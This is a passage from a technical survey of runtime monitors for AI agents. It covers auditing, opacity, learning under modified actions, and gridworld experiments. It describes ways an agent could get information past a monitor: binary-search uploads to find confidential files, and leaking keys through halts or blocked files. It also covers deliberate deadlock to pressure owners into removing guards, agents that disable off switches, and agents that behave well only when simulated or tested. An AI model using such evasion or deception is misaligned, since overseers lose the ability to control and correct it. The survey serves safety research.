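Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim introduced a definition that requires the probability that a value lies in some small interval to be similar before and after the user receives the answers. They show that a simulatable auditor can handle sum queries under this definition.

### The price in refused queries

A simulatable auditor refuses many queries that it could have answered without harm. In Nissim's first example, answering a query for the maximum is harmful only if the numbers are 5, 5 and 5, but the auditor also has to refuse the query when they are 2, 4 and 9.

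The auditor has to refuse the most queries when the data is yes-or-no. Suppose each value is 1 if a patient has a certain disease and 0 otherwise, and a user asks how many people in a group have it. The answer might equal the size of the group, which would reveal that everyone in it has the disease. An auditor that must prevent every exact disclosure, and must decide whether to answer without looking at the data, therefore has to refuse every such query.

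Shmatikov notes that one possible response to this difficulty is to let the auditor look at the actual values. The auditor could then answer a query about two people when exactly one of them is ill. But a refusal would reveal that both are ill or both are well, so a user who already knew whether one was ill would learn whether the other was. With yes-or-no data, an owner who wants exact answers has to choose between an auditor that answers nothing and one whose refusals reveal information.

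*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead proposes an auditor that computes everything each refusal discloses and accounts for it when judging later queries. In the example with values between 0 and 100, this auditor would determine that answering d₂ + d₃ is no longer safe. Tracking past leaks would not be enough in the example with three fives, because the first refusal already discloses everything. The auditor also has to refuse on some harmless databases, so that a refusal has more than one explanation.

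Simulatable auditing protects only against users whose knowledge comes from the database. A person who knows their own value can ask for the sum of that value and a colleague's, then subtract their own to learn the colleague's. Two users can also combine their answers if the auditor keeps a separate history for each of them.

The same reasoning applies to monitors for AI agents. An agent can predict every block under "no Send after FileRead", so it learns nothing from being blocked. But blocks that depend on hidden file labels reveal which files are confidential. If one of 1,024 files is confidential, the agent can pack half of them into an archive and try to upload it. The monitor's response reveals which half contains the confidential file. By halving the remaining files each time, the agent can find it in ten attempts. The owner can prevent this by blocking every upload of a file whose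 label the agent doesn't know, but this also blocks many harmless uploads.

### Leaking a secret by stopping

*Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, 2008) shows that a program that produces output as it runs can leak more than one bit of information by failing to terminate. Researchers had often claimed that nontermination leaks at most one bit, and the same might seem true of a halt by a truncation monitor, which has no other response.

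Some tools examine a program's text to make sure that its public output doesn't depend on a secret. This rule compares different runs, so it is not a property. The tools reject a program that prints inside a loop whose length depends on the secret. But they ignore leaks that occur only through whether the program terminates, because a stricter check would reject too many useful programs.

One of the paper's examples takes advantage of this. The program counts up from 0, prints each number on a public channel, and enters an infinite loop after printing the number that equals the secret. An observer who sees 0, 1, 2, 3 and then nothing learns that the secret is 3. Three established tools, Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, accept such programs because the part that depends on the secret prints nothing. The claim about one bit is true only for a program whose sole output comes at the end.

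Askarov and colleagues point out that their results do not depend on how the program stops, so a crash works as well as an infinite loop. A halt by a monitor should therefore work too. The program counts on a public channel and attempts a forbidden action when it reaches the secret. A truncation monitor halts the program before the action happens, which leaves the secret as the last number on the channel. A suppression monitor would drop the action and let the count continue, though the program could still stop itself.

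The paper also proves how slow this kind of leak has to be. If a program passes one of these checks, the secret can't change what it prints, only how far it gets. For a given public input, every possible output is an initial part of one fixed sequence. An observer who waits for at most t outputs can therefore distinguish at most t + 1 cases. A secret of N bits has 2ᴺ possible values, so to be certain of identifying it, the observer needs

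t ≥ 2ᴺ − 1.

The time needed to leak the secret grows exponentially with its length, so no program of this kind can leak it reliably in polynomial time. If all values of an N-bit secret are equally likely, a blind guess succeeds with probability 1/2ᴺ, and watching t outputs raises that probability by at most t/2ᴺ. For a 128-bit encryption key and a billion outputs, the increase is at most about 3 in 10³⁰.

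Shorter secrets are much less safe. Askarov and colleagues built a version of the counting program in FlowCaml, with a second process that regularly checked whether the count was still changing. On a 3 GHz processor, it leaked a 32-bit number in under six seconds. They estimate it would take 18 and a half days to leak a credit card number, which contains about 50 bits. Leaking a four-digit PIN would take at most 10,000 outputs.

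These limits apply to a single run. If the owner restarts the program after every halt, the program can leak one bit of a secret per run. On the seventh run, for instance, it halts only if the seventh bit is 1. Leaking a 128-bit key this way takes 128 runs. Programs that run in parallel can also divide the bits among themselves. An owner who automatically restarts a halted agent should therefore limit the number of restarts.

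A monitor that drops single actions can leak information just as fast within one run if an outsider can see which actions are missing. Suppose an agent has 128 harmless files and a document labelled confidential. It copies the document over file number j only if bit j of the 128-bit key is 1, then tries to upload all the files. The monitor blocks exactly the overwritten files, and the outsider reads the key from the gaps. An agent that can choose which harmless files to upload could leak the key without the monitor by leaving some out, so the monitor adds a leak only where the owner has already removed that choice.

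### An insertion rule that works only while unknown

So far, the monitor's rule has been public. Research on opacity studies what happens to an enforcement rule when an adversary discovers it. A system is opaque if an observer can never be sure that it is in a secret state. This means that every run ending in a secret state must look the same to the observer as some run ending in a non-secret state.

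If a system is not opaque, its owner can add fictitious events to its output. Ji, Wu and Lafortune (2018), in *Enforcement of opacity by public and private insertion functions*, study rules for doing this. The observer knows how the system works and cannot tell a fictitious event from a real one. Such a rule changes only what the observer sees, whereas the insertion monitors of Bauer and colleagues add to what the system does.

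Their first example is a small automaton with the events *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The system can produce *dabc* without entering a secret state. It can also produce *abc*, which ends in a secret state although its prefix *ab* does not, and *b*, which leads straight to a secret state. The owner considers two rules that both insert *d* before an initial *a*. Before an initial *b*, the first inserts *a* and the second inserts *da*.

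| Real events | Ends in a secret state? | Output under the first rule | Output under the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *dabc* | No | *dabc* | *dabc* |
| *ab* | No | *dab* | *dab* |
| *abc* | Yes | *dabc* | *dabc* |
| *b* | Yes | *ab* | *dab* |

The first rule works on an observer who doesn't know it, because every output it produces looks like a real run that avoids the secret states. But an observer who knows the rule can tell from *ab* that the system is in a secret state. If the system had really produced *ab*, the rule would have turned it into *dab*. The only other source of *ab* is *b*, which leads to a secret state.

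The second rule also changes *b* to *dab*. An observer who sees *dab* and knows the rule still can't tell whether the system produced *dab*, *ab* or *b*, two of which are innocent.

### The condition for a rule that works when known

Ji and colleagues define two requirements. Let S be the set of all event sequences an observer could see from the unmodified system, and let G be the subset of safe sequences, which never reveal that the system is in a secret state. An insertion rule f turns each sequence s into an output f(s). It must handle every sequence in S because the owner does not want to interfere with the system itself.

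- The rule is privately safe if f(s) is in G for every s in S.
- The rule is publicly safe if for every s in S there is some t in G with f(t) = f(s).

Private safety means that every output looks innocent to someone who takes it at face value. Public safety means that every output has an innocent source, even for someone who knows f. The first rule in the table is privately but not publicly safe, because no sequence in G produces *ab*. The second rule is safe in both senses.

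A rule that is safe when the observer knows it can reveal the secret when the observer doesn't. Suppose a system can produce only *ab*, which is secret, and *b*, which is not, and the rule turns *b* into *ab*. An observer who knows the rule sees *ab* every time and learns nothing. Without knowing the rule, the observer would take *ab* at face value and conclude that the system is in a secret state, which is correct whenever the system really produced *ab*. Ji and colleagues look for rules that are safe in both cases.

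Designers have practical reasons not to rely on keeping a monitor's rule secret. An observer can collect enough of the monitor's output to reconstruct the rule with a learning algorithm. An observer who knows what the designer was trying to optimize can also run the same design procedure and get the same rule. The owner may also want to publish the rule, as cryptographers publish their methods.

The main result is that a rule satisfying both requirements exists exactly when a privately safe rule exists. If the owner can hide the secret from an observer who doesn't know the rule, the owner can also hide it from one who does, though possibly with a different rule.

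The proof shows how to construct such a rule. At each event, the new rule inserts nothing if it can still keep all later output safe. Otherwise it inserts the longest sequence available, ignoring repeated loops. In the example, the rule can insert either *a* or *da* before an initial *b*, so it inserts *da*. The choice matters because *ab* is safe at first but a following *c* would lead to a secret state, while no continuation of *dab* reveals a secret. The rule turns every risky sequence into one of these permanently safe sequences and leaves those unchanged when they really occur, so every output could be exactly what the system did.

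The time needed to build the rule grows with the sixth power of the number of states in a model of what the observer can infer. That model can be exponentially larger than the system.

Sometimes no insertion rule works, even if the observer doesn't know the rule. If a secret run contains *b* twice and no safe run does, adding events can't make the secret run look safe. The owner then needs a rule that can also erase events. Ji, Yin and Lafortune (2019), in *Opacity Enforcement Using Nondeterministic Publicly Known Edit Functions*, study rules that insert and erase events at random. The observer knows the possible choices but not which one the rule will make. They show that a random rule can meet both requirements where a deterministic one fails. For example, if constraints on editing force two secret runs to produce different outputs and only one safe run is available, a deterministic rule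 can make the safe run match only one of them, while a random rule can make it match each some of the time.

The definitions require only that an innocent explanation is possible, however unlikely. If the safe run produces a given output once in a million times and a secret run always produces it, an observer who sees that output can be almost certain of the secret.

### An observer who cannot act

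The adversary in these papers on opacity only observes the system. It is not the monitored agent, and the system has no goal and does not try to help it. The results therefore do not show that a publicly safe rule would withstand a strategic agent inside the system. Under the second rule in the table, such an agent could decide whether *c* follows *ab*, and an accomplice outside would see either *dabc* or *dab*. The agent could send a message this way even though the rule would still hide whether the system was in a secret state.

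Designers can still learn from the opacity result that a rule's success while it is unknown doesn't show it will work on an agent that has read it. Simulatable auditing carries over more directly, because the database user is the monitored party and chooses each query after seeing the response to the last. It is also stricter than opacity, which requires only one innocent alternative, because a simulatable auditor must respond the same way for every database the user considers possible.

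This difference matters when an agent can try again. Suppose 1% of a company's files are confidential. The monitor blocks every upload of a confidential file and a random tenth of other uploads, so that a block doesn't prove the file is confidential. After one block, the chance that the file is confidential rises from 1% to about 9%. If the monitor makes a new random choice each time, the agent can repeat the upload, and after three blocks in a row the chance is about 91%. A passive observer would have to wait for someone else to repeat the upload. The company can keep the chance at 9% by making the random choice once for each file and applying it to every copy.

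## Analyses of what an optimising agent does under enforcement

An agent trained with rewards will repeat an upload until the blocks reveal a label only if training gave it a reason to. Langlois and Everitt work out which standard learning algorithms give an agent such a reason when a monitor can change its actions.

### A decision process with a monitor in it

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, which contains everything that affects what can happen next. The agent takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing a in s. This is a different sense of "policy" from the one a monitor enforces. The aim is to find the π with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all rewards after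 multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less.

In a standard Markov decision process, the agent always does what it chooses. Langlois and Everitt's modified-action Markov decision process adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. A simple gate sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest proportionally so that they sum to one. If the agent's policy gives a forbidden action probability 0.6 and two permitted actions 0.3 and 0.1, the permitted actions happen with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25.

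Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who simulates the agent in other situations or tries to interpret its neural network's activations. It covers accidents too, such as a damaged motor that no longer does what the agent commands.

P_A depends on the current state but not on earlier ones, so to represent the monitor for "no Send after FileRead", the state must record whether the agent has read a file. The agent's own actions change this part of the state, so history steering means choosing which states to try to reach.

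### Two incentives

An agent has an adversarial state incentive if it prefers to move to states where the monitor constrains it less. For example, it might get a *confirm* on record so that a gate will allow a payment. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it shapes its current choice, or its whole policy, to avoid triggering the monitor. It might reword a message so that a judge no longer recognises the personal data in it, or adjust its network so that it only looks harmless to a supervisor who inspects it. But an agent that stops proposing forbidden payments because they earn nothing is responding to the same incentive, so "adversarial" does not always imply harm.

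A learning algorithm can have either incentive only if the policy it produces depends on the monitor's rule. Langlois and Everitt test for this with causal diagrams. For either incentive to exist, the monitor's rule must affect some reward by two routes, one through the agent's choice of policy and one that bypasses it. If the routes can meet before the first has passed through a state, the agent may gain by changing the action it proposes now (the policy incentive). If they can meet at a state or later, the agent may gain by going to a different state (the state incentive).

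### Four learning objectives

Suppose an agent connects to one of two servers and then sends one item. On the monitored server, sending a confidential file would earn 10, a paraphrase of the file 8, and a harmless report 6. The monitor replaces any attempt to send the file with doing nothing, which earns 0, but it does not recognise the paraphrase. The other server has no monitor but a poor connection, and the agent's best option there is to send the file for 4. Connecting earns nothing, and discounting is negligible.

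Reward maximisation is the most direct objective. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return when the monitor is running:

π = arg max E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … | π].

Evolution strategies approximate this objective by trying many slightly different policies, comparing their total rewards and moving towards the better ones. They do not update after single steps. Langlois and Everitt's first proposition, which follows directly from the definitions, is that a policy meets this objective exactly when it is optimal with the monitor in place. The objective admits both incentives. In the example, the agent connects to the monitored server and sends the paraphrase.

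Most algorithms learn from individual steps instead, because total reward alone is a slow guide. They estimate a value Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking a in s. Under Bellman optimality, the estimate assumes that the agent will make the best choice at every later step:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

Q-learning approaches this solution by trial and error. When action a happens in state s, earns r and leads to s′, the algorithm makes the update

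Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where α is a small learning rate. P_A does not appear in the Bellman equation, so its solution is the same as it would be without a monitor. An agent with these values acts as if every action it chooses will happen, and it has neither incentive. In the example, it connects to the monitored server for the 10 and attempts to send the file every time, although the monitor always stops it. Under the payment gate, it would have no reason to seek a *confirm* merely to unlock a payment, because it values the payment as if the gate would allow it.

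An algorithm called Sarsa replaces the best next action with the next action a′ under the agent's current policy:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

When a monitor is present, the a′ in Sarsa's update can be either the action drawn from the agent's policy or the action actually executed. Virtual Sarsa uses the action drawn from the policy, even if the monitor replaces it. The underlying equation again leaves out P_A, and Langlois and Everitt prove that a policy meets this objective exactly when it is optimal without the monitor. Virtual Sarsa therefore has neither incentive and makes the same choices as Q-learning.

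Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually happens next, so its values are correct for a future in which the monitor keeps intervening. But the agent still picks its current action by comparing values that assume the action will go through, so it has the state incentive and not the policy incentive. On the monitored server, it would attempt to send the file because that action has the highest value there, 10. When it chooses a server, however, it expects to earn 0 on the monitored one, so it connects to the other.

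| Objective | Algorithm | Behaviour in the example | Reward | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Sends the paraphrase on the monitored server | 8 | State and policy |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | Attempts the file on the monitored server | 0 | Neither |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | Attempts the file on the monitored server | 0 | Neither |
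| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Sends the file on the unmonitored server | 4 | State only |

Earlier experimenters suspected that an algorithm accounts for the monitor if it learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, but not if it learns about a different one, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about its own policy but does not account for the monitor.

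Empirical Sarsa may have no policy to settle on. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, the agent can stop for a reward of 2, stop for −2, or continue, which earns 1 and returns it to the same choice. The discount factor is 0.9. If the agent's policy is certain to continue, the monitor makes it stop for −2 instead. As long as the agent sometimes stops for 2, continuing is worth at least 2.8, so the agent should always continue. Once it does, the monitor intervenes, and the value of continuing falls to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. The agent should then stop for 2, which makes continuing the better choice again.

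### What the learner has to experience

Langlois and Everitt also prove that Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa converge to these values, though empirical Sarsa does so only if a solution exists. The proofs cover algorithms that store one number for each state and action. They assume that learning rates shrink at a suitable pace and that every action happens in every state infinitely often.

A reliable monitor breaks the last condition, because a learner that never gets the confidential file through never receives the 10. Q-learning updates the value of the action that happened, so its estimate for sending the file never changes. An agent that starts with a high estimate will keep trying to send the file. One that starts at zero will learn that the paraphrase earns 8 and send that instead, just as the reward maximiser does. The guarantee that a learner ignores the monitor therefore doesn't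 cover a monitor that never fails. Making the agent explore at random doesn't restore the guarantee, because the monitor can override the exploratory actions too.

Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, looks for monitors that avoid this problem by blocking an action according to how the agent reached its current state. Suppose a robot on a grid tends to malfunction after two moves to the right in a row. If the monitor blocks only the second consecutive move to the right, the robot can still move right from the same square when it arrives from below, so it can eventually try every action everywhere. If the monitor permits a move to the right only after two moves up, the robot can never move right from the bottom two rows, and its estimates for those moves may stay wrong.

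For deterministic, fully known environments, Chen gives an exact condition under which Q-learning with such a monitor still finds the policy that would be best without one. Chen treats this as a benefit because the constraint does not spoil what the robot learns. It is a drawback for an owner who wants the constraint to last, since the learned policy may include two right moves in a row, which the robot could make as soon as someone removes the monitor.

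### The cost of ignoring interventions

Langlois and Everitt suggest choosing a learning algorithm that makes the agent ignore interventions. Such an agent has no learned reason to disable an off switch or move to an unmonitored server. It also doesn't come to rely on a supervisor who is present only during training, such as a safety driver who keeps a car on the road. If the reward is badly designed, the agent's repeated attempts to do something forbidden make the flaw easy to spot.

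The agent may also be useless. In the example, it could have earned 6 by sending the harmless report, but it attempts the file forever and earns nothing.

An algorithm that ignores the monitor can also lead an agent to damage itself. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that will bend its wheels, after which it will often move in a random direction. The damage, like the monitor, makes what happens differ from the action the robot chose, so the algorithm ignores both. The robot plans as though its wheels will still work and takes the shortcut. In Langlois and Everitt's experiments, every algorithm that led the agent to leave an off switch alone also led it to take a drink that randomised its later actions.

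The designer can avoid this trade-off by choosing which action the learner records. If the learner records the executed action, Q-learning ignores any change to the action the agent chose. If it records the chosen action, Q-learning accounts for the change as part of how the environment responds. A designer could therefore record chosen actions when the wheels slip and executed actions when the supervisor intervenes. This works only if the two cases can be told apart during training and the change depends only on the current state and the action the agent chooses there, which rules out a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

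### Policy gradients

Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network's parameters directly instead of estimating a value for every action. One of the simplest, REINFORCE, makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Langlois and Everitt report that REINFORCE behaves differently from all the algorithms above, but leave an exact account to future work.

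The evidence comes from a small problem with three actions that earn 1, 0 and −1. The monitor picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(−3π(a)), where π(a) is the probability the agent gives that action, so the actions the agent favours least happen most often. The reward-maximising algorithm learned to put most of its probability on the worst action and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE responded to the monitor but did not learn to exploit it, dividing its choices almost equally between the best and middle actions and earning −0.54.

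Policy gradient theory suggests why the details of training matter for language models. The standard derivation assumes that the recorded actions come from the agent's own policy. Suppose an agent writes a tool call, and a refusal then appears in its context as ordinary text. If training treats the written call as the action, the assumption holds and the monitor is part of the environment. Training then pushes the model towards whatever earns more reward with the monitor running, and both incentives can arise. If training credits the model with an action that the monitor substituted, the assumption fails and the derivation no longer shows where training will lead. Langlois and Everitt do not prove either claim, and real training may stop well short of the best policy in both cases.

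### When blocking changes the next proposal

An owner choosing a gate wants to know how many violations it will prevent and how much legitimate work it will stop. The obvious method is to run the agent without a gate, label the actions it proposes, and count how many violations a candidate gate would miss and how many compliant actions it would block.

For a single decision, Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result from statistics, which gives the lowest rate of false blocks that any gate with the same information can achieve for each tolerated rate of misses. This holds provided that the gate does not influence what it evaluates.

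Small error rates add up if an agent keeps trying. If a gate misses each violation independently with probability β, the chance that at least one of H attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − β)ᴴ. With β at 5%, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is about 64%. An agent that learns which kinds of proposal the gate misses can do better, because its attempts are then no longer independent.

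Even the formula for repeated attempts assumes that blocking doesn't change what the agent proposes next. Ray uses two small systems to show what can happen when it does. In both, the agent makes two proposals, and the judge gives every proposal the same score, so the gate cannot distinguish violations from compliant actions. The first proposal is a violation with probability q. If the gate allows it, the second is always compliant. The systems differ only after a block:

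- In system A, the second proposal is still compliant.
- In system B, the second proposal is a violation with probability p, perhaps because the agent tries to reach the same goal another way.

Suppose the owner tolerates no violations at all and counts the cost as the expected number of compliant actions that the gate blocks. The gate has to block the first proposal in both systems, since it might be a violation. This blocks a compliant action with probability 1 − q. In system A, the gate can then allow the second proposal, so the total cost is

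1 − q.

In system B, it has to block the second proposal too, which brings the cost to

(1 − q) + (1 − p).

If q is 0.1 and p is 0.5, safety costs 0.9 compliant actions in system A and 1.4 in system B.

If the owner studies both systems without a gate, nothing blocks the first proposal, so the second proposal is always compliant and both systems produce identical data. The judge's error rates are also identical. More data doesn't help, because the systems differ only in what the agent does after a block. Ray concludes that if both systems are possible, no statistical method can determine the cost of safety from judge scores and unmonitored runs.

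If the owner knows how the agent responds to every decision, and the system is small enough to describe completely, Ray shows how to find the best gate with linear programming. Let pₜ be the probability that the current proposal is a violation, λ the price the owner puts on a violation, and wₜ the cost of blocking a compliant action. The gate should block when

λpₜ − wₜ(1 − pₜ) ≥ Γₜ.

Γₜ is the expected future loss after blocking minus the expected future loss after allowing. If blocking has no effect on the future, Γₜ is zero. In system B, Γₜ is positive at the first step because a block leads to another suspicious proposal. The gate should therefore block less readily, unless the loss from a violation is very large.

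The gate's memory also affects the cost. Ray calculated the best possible gates for a two-step model of an agent that may retry, with a 5% limit on unsafe episodes. The cost is 0.551 for a gate that uses the full history, 0.863 for one that uses only the current score and the step number, and 1.137 for one with the same threshold at both steps.

The owner could distinguish systems A and B by testing the agent with a gate in place, but a strategic agent can choose how it responds during testing. If it recognises the test, it could accept every block, as in system A, and start looking for other routes once it is in use.

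### Norms for agents with known goals

Another way to predict an agent's responses is to derive them from its goals. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested people to a desired outcome. In *Norm-based mechanism design* (2016), Bulling and Dastani apply it to rules for software agents. They set out the main definitions in an earlier paper, *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design* (2011).

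In the model, several agents act at the same time, and their combined actions determine the next state. The owner adds two kinds of rule. A counts-as rule defines what counts as a violation, such as parking without paying. A sanction rule attaches a consequence to the violation, such as a fine of 50 euros. The sanction can change any fact about the state, so it can make some moves impossible and others possible.

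Each agent has a list of statements about how events might unfold, written in a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Every statement has a score, and the agent receives the score of the first one that turns out to be true. Suppose a driver's list is as follows:

1. I park without paying and never receive a fine: 3.
2. I park and never receive a fine: 2.
3. Anything else: 0.

Without norms, the driver parks without paying and scores 3. With the norms, parking without paying leads to a fine and scores 0, so the driver pays and scores 2. If fines weren't on the driver's list, the norms would have no effect. Bulling and Dastani note that an agent is insensitive to sanctions if its preferences concern only facts that the norms cannot change.

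With several agents, the predicted outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The owner specifies the desired behaviour for each set of preferences the agents might have. A set of norms implements this behaviour if, for each set of preferences, every equilibrium produces the behaviour specified for that set.

In Bulling and Dastani's example, two agents each show heads or tails. The agents want the sides to differ, but the owner wants them to match. Without norms, the sides differ in every equilibrium. The owner then adds a sanction that changes the state reached when the sides differ. In Bulling and Dastani's construction, this makes it impossible for the agents to choose different sides, so the sanction works like a gate even though the owner wrote it as a penalty. The sides match in both remaining equilibria.

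Checking whether given norms work is Π₂ᴾ-complete, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of problem classes that starts with NP. For every combination of strategies that produces the wrong behaviour, the check has to find an agent that could gain by deviating. Determining whether any suitable norms exist is Σ₃ᴾ-complete, one level higher, because it adds a search over all sets of norms. Computer scientists generally believe both problems are harder than those in NP.

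Under the 2011 definition, norms that produce a game with no equilibrium pass the test, because there is no bad equilibrium to find. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (2023) closes this loophole in a related model, where an owner spends a limited budget on incentives. Its "strong implementation" requires at least one equilibrium to exist and all equilibria to meet the goal. Its "weak implementation" requires only that some equilibrium meets the goal, so the agents may settle on one that doesn't.

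The main assumption in Bulling and Dastani's approach is that the owner has listed the agents' true preferences. If an agent wants something that is not on the list, the result doesn't cover its behaviour, and an agent that expects stricter norms has a reason to hide what it wants. The 2011 model also limits agents to strategies that depend only on the current state. It considers deviations by one agent at a time, so it doesn't rule out two agents breaking a rule together when neither would gain by doing so alone.

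### Guards that look a few steps ahead

A guarantee that holds for every possible goal doesn't require a list of preferences. In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) study how far ahead a monitor must look to prevent violations. Their monitor, called a guard, takes the history so far and returns the set of permitted next states. It enforces a norm if it is sound, and enforces it perfectly if it also permits every compliant run. To avoid deadlock, it must always permit at least one next state.

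Suppose a system starts in s₀ and can go one of two ways:

- s₀ → s₁ → s₂ → s₃, where it stays in s₃ forever, or
- s₀ → s₄ → s₅, where it stays in s₅ forever.

The norm forbids s₃. A guard that checks three steps ahead from s₀ detects that the move to s₁ leads to s₃, so it permits only the move to s₄. A guard that checks two steps ahead finds s₁ and s₂, both acceptable, and permits the move to s₁. At s₁ it detects s₃ ahead and has no move it can permit. An agent that can look further ahead than the guard could cause this deadlock on purpose, to halt the system or to pressure the owner into switching off the guard.

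Alechina and colleagues show that a long enough lookahead window always allows perfect enforcement of a safety norm. If the norm requires some condition to hold at all times, a window as long as the number of states is sufficient. Some norms need a window as long as the longest path that never repeats a state, which may be impractical in a large system.

A guard can also enforce a liveness norm, such as one requiring a program to eventually release a lock, if the system can comply at all. But the enforcement is generally imperfect, because the guard has to force the release by some deadline, which rules out compliant runs that would have released the lock later.

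For guards written in a temporal logic that can refer to the past and future, Alechina and colleagues' best method for detecting deadlocks can take doubly exponential time. Checking whether a deadlock-free guard enforces a norm is PSPACE-hard.

Safety norms that constrain only a fixed number of consecutive states are much easier to enforce. A backward calculation like the one for the confidential file can list every state from which a violation is unavoidable, in time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the number of transitions. The guard then needs to look only one step ahead to check whether the next state is on the list.

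Alechina and colleagues assume that the guard can disable every transition, and the list is reliable only if that is true. In the case of the confidential file, the list would be too short because the gate could not block the nightly upload.

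## Experiments with learning agents under enforcement

We can predict from an algorithm's objective what an agent will learn under a monitor if training goes well, but in practice the agent can explore too little or settle on a poor policy. Langlois and Everitt therefore ran their four algorithms on problems small enough to trace every choice back to a reward. More recent experiments used shields on robots and measured what happened when the shield made mistakes and when the owner added it late or removed it.

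### A supervisor that simulates the agent

The first problem has three states. Each episode starts in Choice, where the agent decides whether to do a task in a simulation (the state Sim) or for real (the state Real). One time in ten, it lands in the state it did not choose, so it gains experience of both. The task has a flaw that the agent can exploit for extra reward:

| State | Complete the task | Exploit the flaw | Abort |
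|---|---|---|---|
| Sim | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Real | 2 | 3 | −3 |

Any action the agent takes there ends the episode. When the agent enters Real, a supervisor simulates its policy in Sim. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort. The supervisor never checks what the agent is about to do in Real.

Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, for 10 million steps per run, and each algorithm's runs all ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the problem.

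| Algorithm | In Choice | In Sim | In Real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Sim | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

The policy that the supervisor wants, which chooses Real and completes the task in both states, would earn 1.8.

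Q-learning and virtual Sarsa value actions as if they will always go through. Exploiting earns a higher reward than completing in both states, and rewards are higher in Real than in Sim, so the agent chooses Real and tries to exploit. The supervisor then makes it abort every time. These algorithms could learn that exploiting in Real gives a reward of 3 only because they chose actions at random in a tenth of their training steps. With three actions to choose from, the simulated agent failed to exploit in about one of every 15 checks, and in those cases the supervisor let the real agent act.

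Empirical Sarsa also tries to exploit in both states, since it ignores the supervisor when it picks its current action. But it compares Real with Sim using the rewards it actually received, which were nearly always −3 in Real and 1 in Sim. It therefore chooses Sim, which has no supervisor, although it could have earned more by doing the task honestly in Real.

None of these three algorithms learned that good behaviour in Sim would free the agent from the forced abort in Real. An episode includes Sim or Real but never both, so an algorithm that learns from individual steps cannot connect the abort with the agent's behaviour in Sim. All three started with the supervisor's preferred policy because of how they broke ties, and training then led them to policies with lower reward.

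The evolution strategy compares the total rewards of whole policies, so it can find this connection, though it needed far more data. It gives up a reward of 1 in Sim to get 3 in Real. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn", in which an agent performs below its best in some situations so that a supervisor will trust it in more important ones. The algorithm contains no representation of a supervisor or of deception, and it kept this policy because the policy scored higher than the alternatives.

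The trick works only if the agent can tell the simulation from the real task. If it had to behave the same way in both, exploiting would always trigger the supervisor, and completing the task honestly would earn the most reward.

### An off switch and a bottle of whisky

Langlois and Everitt took two more problems from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017). In the off-switch problem, the agent walks to a goal through a cell where a supervisor may stop it for good. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives scores for one version with a 50% chance of interruption. Without an interruption, the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42, while the detour to the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. Pressing the button therefore gives up 4 points but removes the 50% chance of never reaching the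 goal.

In the other problem, a bottle of whisky stands on the direct path to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but random actions then replace 90% of the agent's choices. Langlois and Everitt shrank this grid to four cells by two and biased the random actions away from the goal, because random movement does the agent little harm on a small grid.

Each algorithm got one problem right and the other wrong. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, which ignore any change to the chosen action, left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

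The main text reports 100 million steps and 15 runs per algorithm, but an appendix gives 10 million steps and 10 runs. The result for virtual Sarsa on the off switch is the least reliable, because individual runs switched between strategies during training. Langlois and Everitt attribute the switching to a fixed learning rate.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) showed that Q-learning learns the same policy even when interruptions temporarily replace the agent's policy with a fixed one. Interruptions do change what ordinary Sarsa learns, but a modified version avoids this. Saunders et al. (2018) observed an agent learning to defeat a trained filter on its actions.

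These early experiments show that a training objective alone can produce an agent that disables its off switch or behaves well only in a simulation, but not how often large systems do so. The designers made the button and the simulated task easy to reach, and the agents had millions of attempts at a problem with a handful of states. A large system may never come across such an opportunity in training, or it may recognise one without millions of attempts.

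In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) returned to the off switch with an agent that can also refuse a shutdown request. If the designer does nothing, the agent gets the most reward by walking straight to the goal and refusing any request. If the designer bans or penalises refusals, the agent gets more reward by pressing the button first. If the designer rewards the agent for accepting requests, it gets more reward by looping back to trigger more of them.

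Hudson's remedy changes the reward instead of the learning algorithm. For an action a in state s, the agent immediately receives

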